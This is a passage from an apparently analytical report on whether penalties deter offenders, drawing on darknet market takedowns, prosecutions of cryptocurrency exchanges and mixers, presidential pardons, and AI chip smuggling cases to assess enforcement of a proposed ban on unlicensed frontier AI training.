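AlphaBay's sellers arrived soon after it went offline and mostly kept their old identities. After the police revealed that they had been running Hansa, these arrivals levelled off and the number of sellers with no history began to rise. Van Wegberg and Verburgh suspect that many of these were experienced sellers who had abandoned their names and keys. They compare this to a Michelin-starred restaurant that moves to another city and changes its name and phone number.

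When police only seize a market, its sellers keep the names that customers trust. After the Hansa operation, keeping a name was risky because police might have connected it to a home address or a bank account. A seller could accept the risk of arrest or start again under a new name with no ratings. Losing those ratings is a real setback, but a seller who starts again has not been deterred from the trade.

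The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Some of the sellers with no history may really have been new, drawn in by the publicity, and the researchers don't report how many such sellers usually joined. Hansa was also much smaller than AlphaBay, so fewer of its sellers would have moved to Dream Market in any case. The data end about six weeks after the announcement. The search engine has since closed, so nobody can repeat the study in the same way.

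Ladegaard's count of markets covers a longer period and does point to a more lasting effect.

| | Onymous (2014) | Bayonet (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Markets before | 19 | 26 |
| Markets soon after | 12 | 17 |
| Later count | 22, after about six months | 17, after about eleven months |

The number of shops run by a single seller also fell after Bayonet, from 20 to 16 and then to 10. But counting websites gives a big market the same weight as a tiny one. Bayonet removed two well-known markets at once, so distrust may not be the only reason its effect lasted longer.

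Dutch police tried to sustain the fear by arresting about a dozen of Hansa's top dealers and later visiting 37 buyers at home. They let all but one of the buyers off with a warning, according to The Next Web, and an officer said police wanted people to know they weren't anonymous. This is similar to the NCA's approach to booter customers.

### Arrests from old records in 2025 and 2026

Police now use seized markets mainly to identify sellers and buyers. In May 2025 they announced 270 arrests of sellers and buyers in ten countries under Operation RapTor (*Global Dark Web Sting Sees 270 Arrested*, Infosecurity Magazine). The evidence came from markets they had already closed. Europol described a takedown as the start of further investigations (quoted in *Operation RapTor led to the arrest of 270 dark web vendors*, Security Affairs).

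Police shut down the next large market, Archetyp, in June 2025. *Europol Dismantles ‘Archetyp’ Dark Web Drug Market* (Constantinescu, 2025) reports that it had run for more than five years, with over 600,000 users and about €250 million in sales. Spanish police arrested its alleged administrator, a 30-year-old German. He appears to be the man who was arrested in Barcelona in June 2025 and charged in August 2026, according to Euronews' *Alleged operator of major darknet drugs platform charged in Germany* (2026).

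*An archetypal drug market*, a study by the organised crime research group GI-TOC, reports that sellers from the drug market Archetyp were back on forums within hours of its closure. Many then moved to two other markets, Abacus and TorZon. The group describes the recovery as faster and larger than those after earlier closures.

Police kept looking for Archetyp's users, however. Operation TorNado, which ran from May 2025 to October 2026, led to 354 arrests of people who had traded on Archetyp, on four other closed markets or through other channels. Police seized more than 5.7 tonnes of drugs and $234 million in cash and cryptocurrency, according to King (2026), in *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests*.

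Even if every one of those 354 people had used Archetyp, they would be about one in 1,700 of its users. The risk of arrest must be higher for big sellers, whom police pursue first, and much lower for someone who bought a few pills. The arrests also come late, sometimes years after the sales. A seller who faces no consequences for a year or two may reasonably conclude there won't be any.

It isn't clear whether these operations have reduced the trade. Europol's annual threat assessment, published in April 2026, found that general-purpose markets had shrunk. Piracy Monitor's *Europol*, a summary of the assessment, reports that users still move to new markets after a takedown, but that these no longer last long enough to become large. *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (Zorz, 2026) adds that criminals move to replacements quickly and that markets are splitting into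 sites that each specialise in one kind of crime. Smaller markets are probably less convenient for buyers. But Europol is assessing its own work, and sales on encrypted messaging apps, which have no public ratings, are much harder to count.

### Why someone else takes over

Ladegaard's study of a single arrest shows most clearly how replacement works. On 16 December 2014, Dutch police arrested a 55-year-old man who sold MDMA, the drug in ecstasy, as HollandOnline and was one of the two biggest Dutch MDMA sellers on Agora. Police said nothing about the arrest until March, so his competitors had no particular reason to be afraid. Any change in their sales before then therefore shows what happens when police remove a seller without scaring the others.

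Ladegaard compared 19 established Dutch sellers, including HollandOnline, over several weeks before and after the arrest, leaving out Christmas.

| Weekly MDMA revenue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HollandOnline | $11,787 | $0 |
| The other 18 sellers | $33,211 | $40,195 |
| Total | $44,998 | $40,195 |

The others gained about $7,000 a week, or roughly 60% of what HollandOnline had been earning. One seller's revenue quadrupled, while eight of the 18 lost business. Because the results varied so much, chance could account for some of the change. Ladegaard calls the arrest moderately successful, but his statistical estimate is that it reduced total Dutch MDMA revenue by only about 2%, too little to distinguish from zero.

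Buyers still wanted MDMA after the arrest, and they could find another supplier on the same web page. Silk Road had only one real competitor when it opened, but between 2014 and 2018 buyers could choose from an average of 18 markets.

Starting to sell also costs little. A new dealer needs drugs, a computer and a way to post parcels, and some attract their first customers with free samples. Opening a market takes more skill, but the software and the business model are well known.

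An experienced seller can carry a reputation from one market to another. Archetyp encouraged sellers to sign a message with the PGP key they had used on earlier markets. Anyone could check the signature and confirm that the new account belonged to the same person. Sellers still have their keys after police seize a market's servers and all the ratings stored on them.

Demand for frontier AI is similar, but entering the market costs far more. If a court imprisoned a company's leaders for an unlicensed training run, no newcomer could buy thousands of chips and replace the company within weeks. Existing developers could still take over its customers, much as the established Dutch sellers did. That would be harmless, and perhaps even what lawmakers want, if those developers stayed within the legal limit, but it would defeat the purpose of the ban if the customers went to a developer abroad who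 used the extra revenue to train a larger model.

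## Companies prosecuted for moving money without a licence

Unlike a drug dealer, a cryptocurrency exchange can apply for a licence to do business. American law makes it a felony to run a money-transmitting business without a licence, and prosecutors have used this law against some of the world's largest exchanges. The law is the closest existing match in legal form to a ban on unlicensed AI training. Several of the defendants also resemble AI developers more than ransomware gangs do, because they ran large companies that had lawyers and investors and could have done the same business legally.

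### What the defendant has to know

The offence is in section 1960 of the federal criminal code. It applies to anyone who knowingly runs, supervises or owns all or part of an unlicensed money-transmitting business, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. US Code's *Prohibition of unlicensed money transmitting businesses* (2022) gives three ways in which a business can count as unlicensed:

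- It operates without a state licence in a state that makes this a crime.
- It fails to meet the federal registration requirements.
- It moves money that the defendant knows comes from crime, or that somebody intends to use for crime.

In a state-licence case, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly ran the business, but not that the defendant knew it needed a licence. The 1992 law covered only businesses "knowingly operated" without a licence. A 1994 amendment changed this to "intentionally operated", but defendants could still argue that they didn't know they needed one. Congress removed that defence in the Patriot Act of October 2001. Prosecutors would have to prove slightly more under the Sanders–Casar AI bill, whose criminal penalties require at least recklessness.

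It is easy to check whether a business holds a licence, and most disputes are about whether it needed one. *Second Circuit Affirms Broad Interpretation Of Federal Money Transmitter Laws* (Harris, 2026) describes the case of Mustafa Goklu, who exchanged bitcoin for cash in his car and did about $130,000 of business with an undercover drug agent. The appeals court held that bitcoin counts as "funds" and that handing over cash in a car can count as transmitting them. The "precursor" traits in the AI bill would lead to similar disputes over whether a licence was needed.

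In April 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring licence or registration charges in cryptocurrency cases unless the defendant knew of the requirement and wilfully violated it, according to NYU's *DOJ Announces Policy Ending “Regulation by Prosecution” of Digital Assets*. Ignorance is still no defence under the statute, but the department has chosen to treat it as one. A later administration could reverse this policy and, within the usual five-year time limit, charge people for what they did while it was in force. A careful company would therefore have to guess how successive administrations will enforce the law.

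### Five cases compared

The table compares an exchange business built for criminals, two large exchanges that also had many ordinary customers, and two pieces of privacy software.

| Defendant | Main charge | Penalty | Start of conduct to judgment | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty Reserve | Money laundering (founder); unlicensed transmitting (technology chief) | 20 years; 5 years | 10 years (2006–2016) | Closed in 2013 |
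| Binance | Unlicensed transmitting, weak money-laundering controls, sanctions violations | About $4.3 billion; four months for its founder | 6 years (2017–2023) | Operating under a monitor |
| OKX | Unlicensed transmitting | About $505 million | 7 years (2018–2025) | Operating, now with American licences |
| Tornado Cash | Conspiracy to transmit without a licence | One developer convicted, facing up to 5 years | 6 years (2019–2025) | Software still running |
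| Samourai Wallet | Conspiracy to transmit without a licence | 5 years and 4 years | 10 years (2015–2025) | Closed, but copies exist |

#### Liberty Reserve

Arthur Budovsky built Liberty Reserve, a digital currency business in Costa Rica. The Justice Department's *Founder of Liberty Reserve Pleads Guilty to Laundering More Than $250 Million* quotes a prosecutor who said that he developed it after a conviction for unlicensed money transmitting. That case, in New York, ended in probation. The conviction did not deter Budovsky, who responded by moving the same kind of business abroad.

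Liberty Reserve's customers needed to give only a name, an email address and a birthday, according to CNN's *Creator of online money Liberty Reserve gets 20 years in prison* (2016). The company had 5.5 million users when the authorities closed it in 2013, OCCRP reported. Spanish police arrested its creator, Budovsky, that May, and a New York judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2016. Counting from his arrest, the sentence would last until 2033 without any reduction.

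His 20-year sentence was for money laundering, so it is weak evidence about the licence offence. The technology chief, Mark Marmilev, is a better example. The Justice Department's *Chief Technology Officer of Liberty Reserve Sentenced to Five Years in Prison* shows that he got five years, the maximum for conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitter, at a company that had processed more than $16 billion.

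Liberty Reserve never came back, although many booters reopened within a day of a seizure. One likely reason is that it held its customers' balances. A booter customer who finds the new web address loses at most a month's subscription, but Liberty Reserve's users had money frozen and little reason to trust a successor with more. Many criminals moved to other payment services or to bitcoin. One rival, Perfect Money, reportedly stopped accepting new American customers around the same time. That looks like limited deterrence, since it would reduce the company's exposure to American prosecutors without stopping it from serving criminals elsewhere.

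#### Binance and OKX

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, pleaded guilty in November 2023. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, according to the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023). He stepped down and paid $50 million. American Banker's *Binance and CEO plead guilty, agree to pay billions in fines* describes the agreement as designed to keep the company operating. Binance also agreed to leave the American market and to let outside monitors check its compliance for several years.

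OKX pleaded guilty to one count under section 1960. Its official policy barred Americans, but prosecutors said that it sought them out anyway and that one employee advised a would-be customer to enter a random country on the form. American customers made more than $1 trillion of transactions on the exchange, according to Claims Journal (2025). OKX's lawyer stressed that the settlement included no money laundering charge. The Justice Department's *Kucoin Pleads Guilty To Unlicensed Money Transmission Charge* reports that a third exchange, KuCoin, pleaded guilty to the same offence a month before OKX and paid nearly $300 million.

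In April 2025, two months after its plea, OKX opened an American exchange with state licences, which is the kind of result a licensing law is meant to produce. The penalty probably contributed, but the new administration was also much friendlier to cryptocurrency, which made the legal market more attractive. In Becker's model both changes make a company more likely to comply, and one company's decision can't show which mattered more.

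The evidence on Binance is less encouraging. In September 2026 the Justice Department said companies had used the exchange to send $1.5 billion to Iran (Bonk, *DOJ says companies used Binance to funnel $1.5 billion in crypto*, 2026). Binance was still under a court-ordered monitor at the time (Daodu, *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again*, 2026). Prosecutors are reviewing whether it kept to the 2023 agreement. They have not charged the company or its staff, and the investigation may end without charges (FintecDaily, *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款*, 2026, relaying Bloomberg).

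Binance's own investigators found that an even larger sum, $1.7 billion over two years, was transferred to Iranian wallets. About $1.2 billion of it was linked to four accounts associated with one company, Blessed Trust. Binance said it ended its relationship with the company in January, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Investigators Link $1.7 Billion in Transfers to Iranian Wallets*. If the two years ended around then, nearly all the transfers came after the guilty plea.

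But this doesn't show that Binance behaved as badly as before. A company with more investigators will find more suspicious transfers. The new allegations are also about sanctions, not licences. A company can stop operating without a licence and still have weak controls. An AI developer could likewise get a licence and then break its conditions.

#### Developers who never held the money

Tornado Cash and Samourai Wallet are harder cases because their developers say they never controlled anyone's funds. Both are mixers, which combine many users' cryptocurrency so outsiders can't easily tell whose money went where. *DOJ’s New Stance on Crypto Wallets is a Threat to Liberty*, from the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, argues that the law has always been clear that developers who don't hold customers' money aren't money transmitters.

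In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a Tornado Cash developer, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and evade sanctions. His co-defendant Roman Semenov, a Russian national, had not been caught, according to Digital Money Box's *Crypto urges Congress to change DOJ rule used against Tornado Cash devs*. Samourai's founders, Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill, pleaded guilty to a similar conspiracy. In November 2025 a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison, the maximum, and Hill to four.

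Two weeks after Storm's conviction, the Justice Department narrowed its use of the law against people like him. In *Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*, Galeotti told an industry audience that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He said that if software is truly decentralised and leaves users in control of their assets, the department would not approve new charges against its developers for knowingly moving criminal money. The courts have been less lenient with mixers that hold customers' money. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a mixer called Bitcoin Fog, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

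None of these cases eliminated the software. Tornado Cash runs on the computers of the Ethereum network, and nobody can switch it off. Police seized Samourai's servers, but its code was public, and anonymous developers have released their own version. Similarly, if a developer had published an AI model's parameters, convicting the developer would not remove the copies other people had made. Training the model is different because it requires a great deal of equipment in known places, which people can't get by copying code.

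### What gave prosecutors power over the exchanges

The large exchanges pleaded guilty even though they had based themselves in places like the Seychelles, whereas ransomware leaders abroad mostly ignored their indictments. Being outside the United States is therefore not enough by itself to make a defendant safe.

An exchange that wants to keep its banks and large clients for the next twenty years loses far more from a criminal case than the fine. It needs banks so that customers can turn dollars into cryptocurrency and back, and those banks have their own licences to protect. OKX said that most of the American fees it gave up came from a few institutional clients, according to Finance Magnates' *OKX Pleads Guilty to Illegally Operating in the US*. An investment firm with a compliance department is much more likely to leave an exchange under indictment than someone buying drugs on Agora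 is to leave that site.

Prosecutors could also seize the companies' assets. A large exchange has bank accounts, shares in other businesses and customer deposits in many countries, and rumours of a seizure could start a run. Binance's customers withdrew roughly $1 billion in the day after its plea, even though the agreement allowed it to stay open. A contested trial would have been riskier, so Binance had a good reason to settle.

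The people in charge also wanted to be able to travel. Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle to plead guilty. The three founders of BitMEX, an exchange that falsely claimed not to serve Americans, also pleaded guilty, in 2022, along with a senior employee. Prosecutors had indicted all four in October 2020. Each founder agreed to pay $10 million, according to the U.S. Justice Department. Even a billionaire who avoids prison loses something valuable if he can't visit most rich countries or run a public company.

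Monitors are appointed after the plea, so monitoring can't explain why companies settled, but it can raise the chance of catching the next offence. A monitor sees internal records that police would need a warrant for, and the company has to pay for the work. Monitors resemble Nagin's sentinels, except that they arrive after the first crime instead of before it. The Binance investigation, which isn't finished, is a test of how well this works.

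These pressures came at the same time, so the cases can't show how much each contributed. They do suggest that the law is easier to enforce against large companies than against criminals with nothing to lose in the legal economy. Liberty Reserve had few respectable customers to protect, and Budovsky never came forward to settle, so police had to find and extradite him.

### Years of profit before the penalty

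The same cases can also be read as evidence against deterrence. According to the Justice Department's charging document against OKX's owner, *United States of America v. Aux Cayes Fintech Co. Ltd*, the exchange operated illegally from 2018 until at least early 2024. BitMEX filed no reports of suspicious activity for five years. Prosecutors said Zhao told employees it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission", and Binance grew from a start-up into the world's largest exchange while breaking the law.

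OKX's penalty was also small compared with its earnings. Finance Magnates reports that OKX gave up $421 million in fees from American customers and paid an $84 million penalty on top, a fifth of the fees. In Becker's terms, if a company expects to pay back all its fees plus 20% if caught and nothing otherwise, breaking the law is profitable on average unless the chance of being caught is above 83% (421 divided by 505).

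Delayed payment makes the offence even cheaper. If OKX's fees came in evenly between 2018 and early 2024, the company held the average dollar for about four years before paying. At 5% interest, $421 million earns about $91 million in that time, more than the fine. This is only an illustration, because OKX also had costs and its fees surely varied from year to year. But it shows how a company can pay half a billion dollars and still end up roughly where it started, with several years of extra growth.

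The law allowed a much bigger fine for OKX. According to the U.S. Justice Department, a court can fine an offender up to twice the gross gain. If the forfeited fees were the gain, the limit was about $842 million, and OKX's fine was a tenth of that. In 2022 the department asked Congress to double the maximum prison term to ten years and to increase fines for larger businesses. The longer prison term would have made no difference to OKX, because prosecutors charged only the company.

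Binance paid a heavier penalty. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a financial regulator that took part in the settlement, put the company's improper fees from American customers at $1.35 billion. Its total penalty of $4.3 billion was about three times as much, so on the same simple rule the offence would stop being profitable once the chance of being caught passed roughly 31%. This leaves out the value of having become the market leader. Regulators can't take away the customers who joined a fast-growing exchange and stayed as easily as they can recover fees.

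Zhao's own punishment was light. Prosecutors asked for three years in prison, and in April 2024 the judge gave him four months. His $50 million fine was a tiny share of his fortune. The worst part for him may have been stepping down from the company he had founded, a loss that a criminal law can impose without a prison term.

A six-year delay would matter even more for AI. An exchange collects fees over years, but an AI developer would need to evade the authorities for only one training run, which lasts months. It could then use or release the model long before a court reached a verdict. A fine could still reduce the profit, but the harm the ban was meant to prevent might already have happened.

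### How pardons change the calculation

On 23 October 2025 the White House announced that President Trump had pardoned Zhao. Zhao had already served his four months, and Binance did not get its $4.3 billion back, so the pardon undid little of the punishment. But it cleared his record and made it easier for him to return to the business.

Trump pardoned BitMEX's founders and the company itself in March 2025, two months after a judge fined the company $100 million. He had pardoned Silk Road's founder that January. On 4 December 2026, he pardoned Scott Sibella, a former casino president who had let an illegal bookmaker gamble millions of dollars and failed to report it, according to The Nevada Independent's *Trump pardons ex-casino leader who pleaded guilty to not disclosing suspicious transactions* (2026).

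*Trump's pardons forgive financial crimes that came with hundreds of millions* (Auston-Babcock and Shannon, 2026) counted 88 individual pardons in the first year of Trump's second term, excluding the mass pardon for the attack on the Capitol. More than half were for white-collar offences, and the recipients had owed over $298 million in fines and restitution. A report by House Judiciary Democrats (2026) puts the loss to victims at nearly $1.7 billion, though it comes from the president's political opponents and covers a longer period. The White House says it reviews each request carefully and focuses on people whom the previous administration prosecuted too harshly.

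The chance of a pardon lowers the penalty that a calculating offender expects. The developer in the earlier invented example faced an expected punishment of $100 million. If that developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a president would cancel the whole penalty, the expected punishment falls to $70 million. Lawmakers could offset this by making the original penalty about 43% larger, but the chance of a pardon varies between defendants. It is higher for rich and well-connected people than for a 19-year-old who runs a booter, and most people who can pay for a frontier training run are rich and well-connected.

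A presidential pardon covers only federal crimes, so a state could still prosecute, and it gives no protection in Europe or Britain. It also can't restart a data centre that officers have already shut down. The possibility of a pardon therefore weakens deterrence by punishment much more than it weakens interdiction.

No one knows how many executives take pardons into account. Zhao and the BitMEX founders committed their offences years before Trump's second term, so they can't have planned on his help. But later founders have seen them pardoned and might plan on the same.

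### Research on whether punishment deters companies

A handful of famous cases can't show how companies in general respond to punishment. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), the best-known attempt to find out, combined 80 results from 58 studies and sorted them by type of enforcement.

| Kind of enforcement | Effect on offending by companies |
|---|---|
| Law alone | No significant deterrent effect |
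| Punitive sanctions alone | No significant deterrent effect |
| Regulatory policy alone, such as inspections | Significant, but inconsistent between types of study |
| Several of these together | Significant and consistent |

The combined approach also reduced offending by individuals. With inspection alone, a company may fix each problem when someone finds it, then carry on as before until the next visit. A penalty alone depends on someone discovering the offence. Combining them makes discovery more likely and gives the company a reason to worry about it, which is roughly what the earlier arithmetic on p and F would predict.

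Schell-Busey and colleagues concluded that their findings support "responsive regulation", a strategy associated with the criminologist John Braithwaite. A regulator starts with advice and warnings and moves to harsher measures only if a company keeps breaking the rules. Criminal prosecution is available, but most companies should never face it. Most of the bills that rely on evaluation and civil penalties are closer to this model than the Sanders–Casar bill is, although that bill's planned charter system would also give a regulator regular contact with developers.

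The finding of "no significant effect" doesn't prove that laws are useless, since a small or messy set of studies can miss a real but modest effect. Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) praises the work as diligent but notes that the evidence was limited for most of its tests. Braithwaite had an obvious interest in a result that favoured his own theory, so his reservations carry some weight.

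The evaluation organisation 3ie has low confidence in the 2016 paper by Schell-Busey and colleagues but high confidence in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier review by the same team. 3ie bases these ratings on how well a review was carried out and reported, not on whether its conclusion is right. The team ran the search for the 2014 review in the summer of 2012, so that review includes nothing on the cryptocurrency cases. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) sets out plans for an update.

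The research also mostly concerns companies that regulators already know about. Factory inspectors know where to go and can return the next year. The exchanges were similarly visible. Binance's existence was public, and the hard part was proving whom it served. An AI developer with a public product would be just as visible, but inspections could do much less about a training run at a company that regulators had not thought to inspect.

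## Prosecutions for smuggling AI chips

Sending the best AI chips from the United States to China without a licence already carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison, the same as under the Sanders–Casar AI bill. Prosecutors have brought several large cases since late 2025, and researchers have estimated how many chips are still smuggled. Comparing the prosecutions with these estimates gives a rough idea of how well the threat of a 20-year sentence prevents smuggling of the chips, which are what an unlicensed developer would need most.

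### What the export rules forbid

The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants licences and investigates violations. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Prosecutors often add charges of smuggling or conspiracy, which carry lower maximum penalties. Under the 2018 act, they must prove that the defendant acted wilfully, meaning that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. A false shipping document is usually strong evidence of this.

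The United States has often changed which chips need an export licence and how likely it is to grant one. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and it lifted that restriction in July. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 to China, with the government taking a 25% cut, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for certain chips with case-by-case review. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.

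The export rules became stricter again on 19 November 2026, when two main changes took effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. They also need one if they know the chips will go into a data centre that rents a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

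The export rule covers rented computing above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 is rated at just under 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 of them. At full speed, that many chips would take around five months to perform 10^25 operations, the point at which the Sanders–Casar pause would apply. The rule therefore already covers rented computing on about the scale that the AI bill would prohibit, but its penalties apply to the supplier rather than the company that trains the model.

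### The main cases of 2025 and 2026

The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025. By then Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. The department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* values the chips they exported or tried to export at $160 million or more. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. Agents also arrested Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. The authorities seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

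Trump's decision on the H200, one of the two chips in the case, came at the same time as this announcement. Selling the chip without a licence remained a crime, but a prosecutor may find it harder to persuade a jury that a shipment endangered the country if the government now approves similar ones for a fee.

The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw (a co-founder and board member), Ruei-Tsang Chang (a manager in Taiwan) and Ting-Wei Sun (a broker). They allegedly arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and sent many of them on to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks. The indictment also accuses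 them of deceiving the manufacturer's auditors and trying to deceive the government during an inspection.

| Case | Defendants | Goods | Stage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | Hsu and Hao Global; Yuan; Gong | At least $160 million | Hsu and company pleaded guilty, October 2025; Yuan and Gong arrested |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | Hon Ning Ho, Cham Li and two others | 400 older A100 chips; $3.89 million received from China | Charged, November 2025 |
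| Super Micro servers | Liaw, Chang and Sun | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | Liaw and Sun arrested, March 2026; Chang a fugitive |
| Failed orders through Thailand | Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly, Tommy Shad English | About $170 million attempted | Charged, March 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer, California | Greg Lui | More than $300 million | Arrested, October 2026 |

The Department of Justice sets out the charges against Lui in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), in which an FBI official alleges that Lui sold to the Chinese government. Lui could get 20 years, Uko reports in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026).

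Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counted eleven people and about $974 million across every case in the table except the failed orders. The dollar total combines the value of goods with money received. By the end of November, two of the eleven had pleaded guilty (Faisal, 2026, *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*). Two pleas can have led to few prison sentences, so would-be smugglers have seen many arrests but have little idea what a typical sentence will be.

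The headline values can also overstate how much hardware arrived. According to figures from Hsu's plea agreement, 1,776 H100 chips probably reached China. At about $25,000 each, they would have cost $44 million, a little over a quarter of the $160 million in the announcement. But 1,776 H100s running at full speed could perform 10^25 operations in under ten weeks. A smuggling operation far smaller than the Super Micro case could therefore supply a training run that the AI bill would ban.

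### What share of the smuggling prosecutors have charged

The best guess in CNAS (2023), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was that smugglers would get hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or plausibly a few thousand. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the same think tank that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled there in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025). Their paper, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), reports that earlier smuggling of American technology to China had rarely led to criminal or civil penalties.

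The research organisation Epoch AI has since estimated, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), how much computing power was smuggled up to the end of 2025. It uses H100-equivalents so that newer and older chips can be added together. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A similar estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk was 452,000.

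Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The first adds up the cases that prosecutors or journalists have made public, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales that figure up to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. These estimates are reassuringly close, given how little is known about undetected cases and sellers' volumes.

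No official figure exists for the share of this flow that has led to criminal charges, but these sources allow a rough calculation. It rests on four assumptions:

- It counts only American criminal charges, whether or not a court has confirmed them, and leaves out the orders through Thailand because they failed.
- Epoch AI's figures for the smaller cases are right. These are 1,776 H100-equivalents for Hao Global, 126 for Janford Realtor and about 1,600 for ALX Solutions, a Californian company whose operators prosecutors charged in August 2025.
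- Lui's servers offered as much computing power per dollar as Super Micro's, which Epoch AI puts at 141,000 H100-equivalents for $2.5 billion, and all of them left by the end of 2025. That adds about 17,000.
- Between $510 million and $2.5 billion worth of the Super Micro servers reached China.

| Super Micro servers that reached China | H100-equivalents charged, all cases | Share if 290,000 smuggled | Share if 660,000 smuggled | Share if 1.6 million smuggled |
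|---|---|---|---|---|
| $510 million | 49,000 | 17% | 7% | 3% |
| $1.25 billion | 91,000 | 31% | 14% | 6% |
| $2.5 billion | 161,000 | 56% | 24% | 10% |

The indictment suggests that at least half of the Super Micro servers went to China, so the central figure of 14% is a reasonable guess. Singapore has prosecuted a separate group for fraud involving servers that Epoch AI counts as equivalent to about 15,600 H100s. Including these servers would add only two percentage points to the 14%.

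This calculation is partly circular. To estimate the total from known cases, Epoch AI had to assume a detection rate, with a median of about 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true rate is lower, the total is larger and the charged share smaller. The method based on sellers in China doesn't have this problem, but its range is even wider.

The share of chips behind charges is also a poor guide to an individual smuggler's risk of arrest. The Super Micro case accounts for more than three-quarters of the central figure but has only three defendants. In 2024 reporters found more than 70 distributors in China, many of them selling a few dozen chips a month, and few of those sales would interest an American prosecutor. One more large case could also change the share considerably. Epoch AI lists about 111,000 H100-equivalents as possibly missing from data centres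 belonging to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. If all of those chips went to China and prosecutors charged someone over them, the share would rise from 14% to 31%.

### Why so few cases reached a court

BIS has always been small for this task. In 2023 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and four of the five cases in the table involve goods sent, or meant to be sent, through Southeast Asia.

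Former employees also accuse the Commerce Department's leaders of hindering investigators. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes a CBS News report that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025. Investigators reportedly began passing cases to the FBI out of frustration with interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former officials describe "chaos" and failures to act on evidence.

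These are accusations, and the White House says Trump has complete confidence in Lutnick. *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Lutnick will testify to a Senate committee on 17 December 2026. Senators want to know why the department took so long to blacklist Megaspeed, and some members of Congress have suggested taking export controls away from Lutnick.

If the accusations are true, the probability of punishment fell in 2025 while the maximum sentence stayed at 20 years. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled that year, from about 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. The restriction on the H20 and the arrival of better chips probably explain much of that increase, and few smugglers could have known what was happening inside the department. Still, enforcement by an agency that licensed AI training would also depend on whether its political leaders wanted cases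 to go ahead.

Even successful investigations mostly came too late to keep the chips out of China. The Super Micro indictment appeared ten months after the shipments it describes in most detail. Hsu pleaded guilty only five months after the last exports. Both cases moved much faster than those against cryptocurrency exchanges, but a developer could still complete a training run in that time.

Zheng, Kelly and English allegedly tried to buy 750 servers through Thailand, 600 of them with restricted chips, but the deal seems to have collapsed by February 2024. According to The Daily Signal, Nvidia and Super Micro alerted the authorities. Prosecutors didn't announce charges until March 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI technology* (2026). The delay hardly mattered by then because, in the terms of the earlier model, the suppliers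 had raised q, the chance of interdiction, more than two years before the courts could apply p.

### Buying or renting chips in a third country

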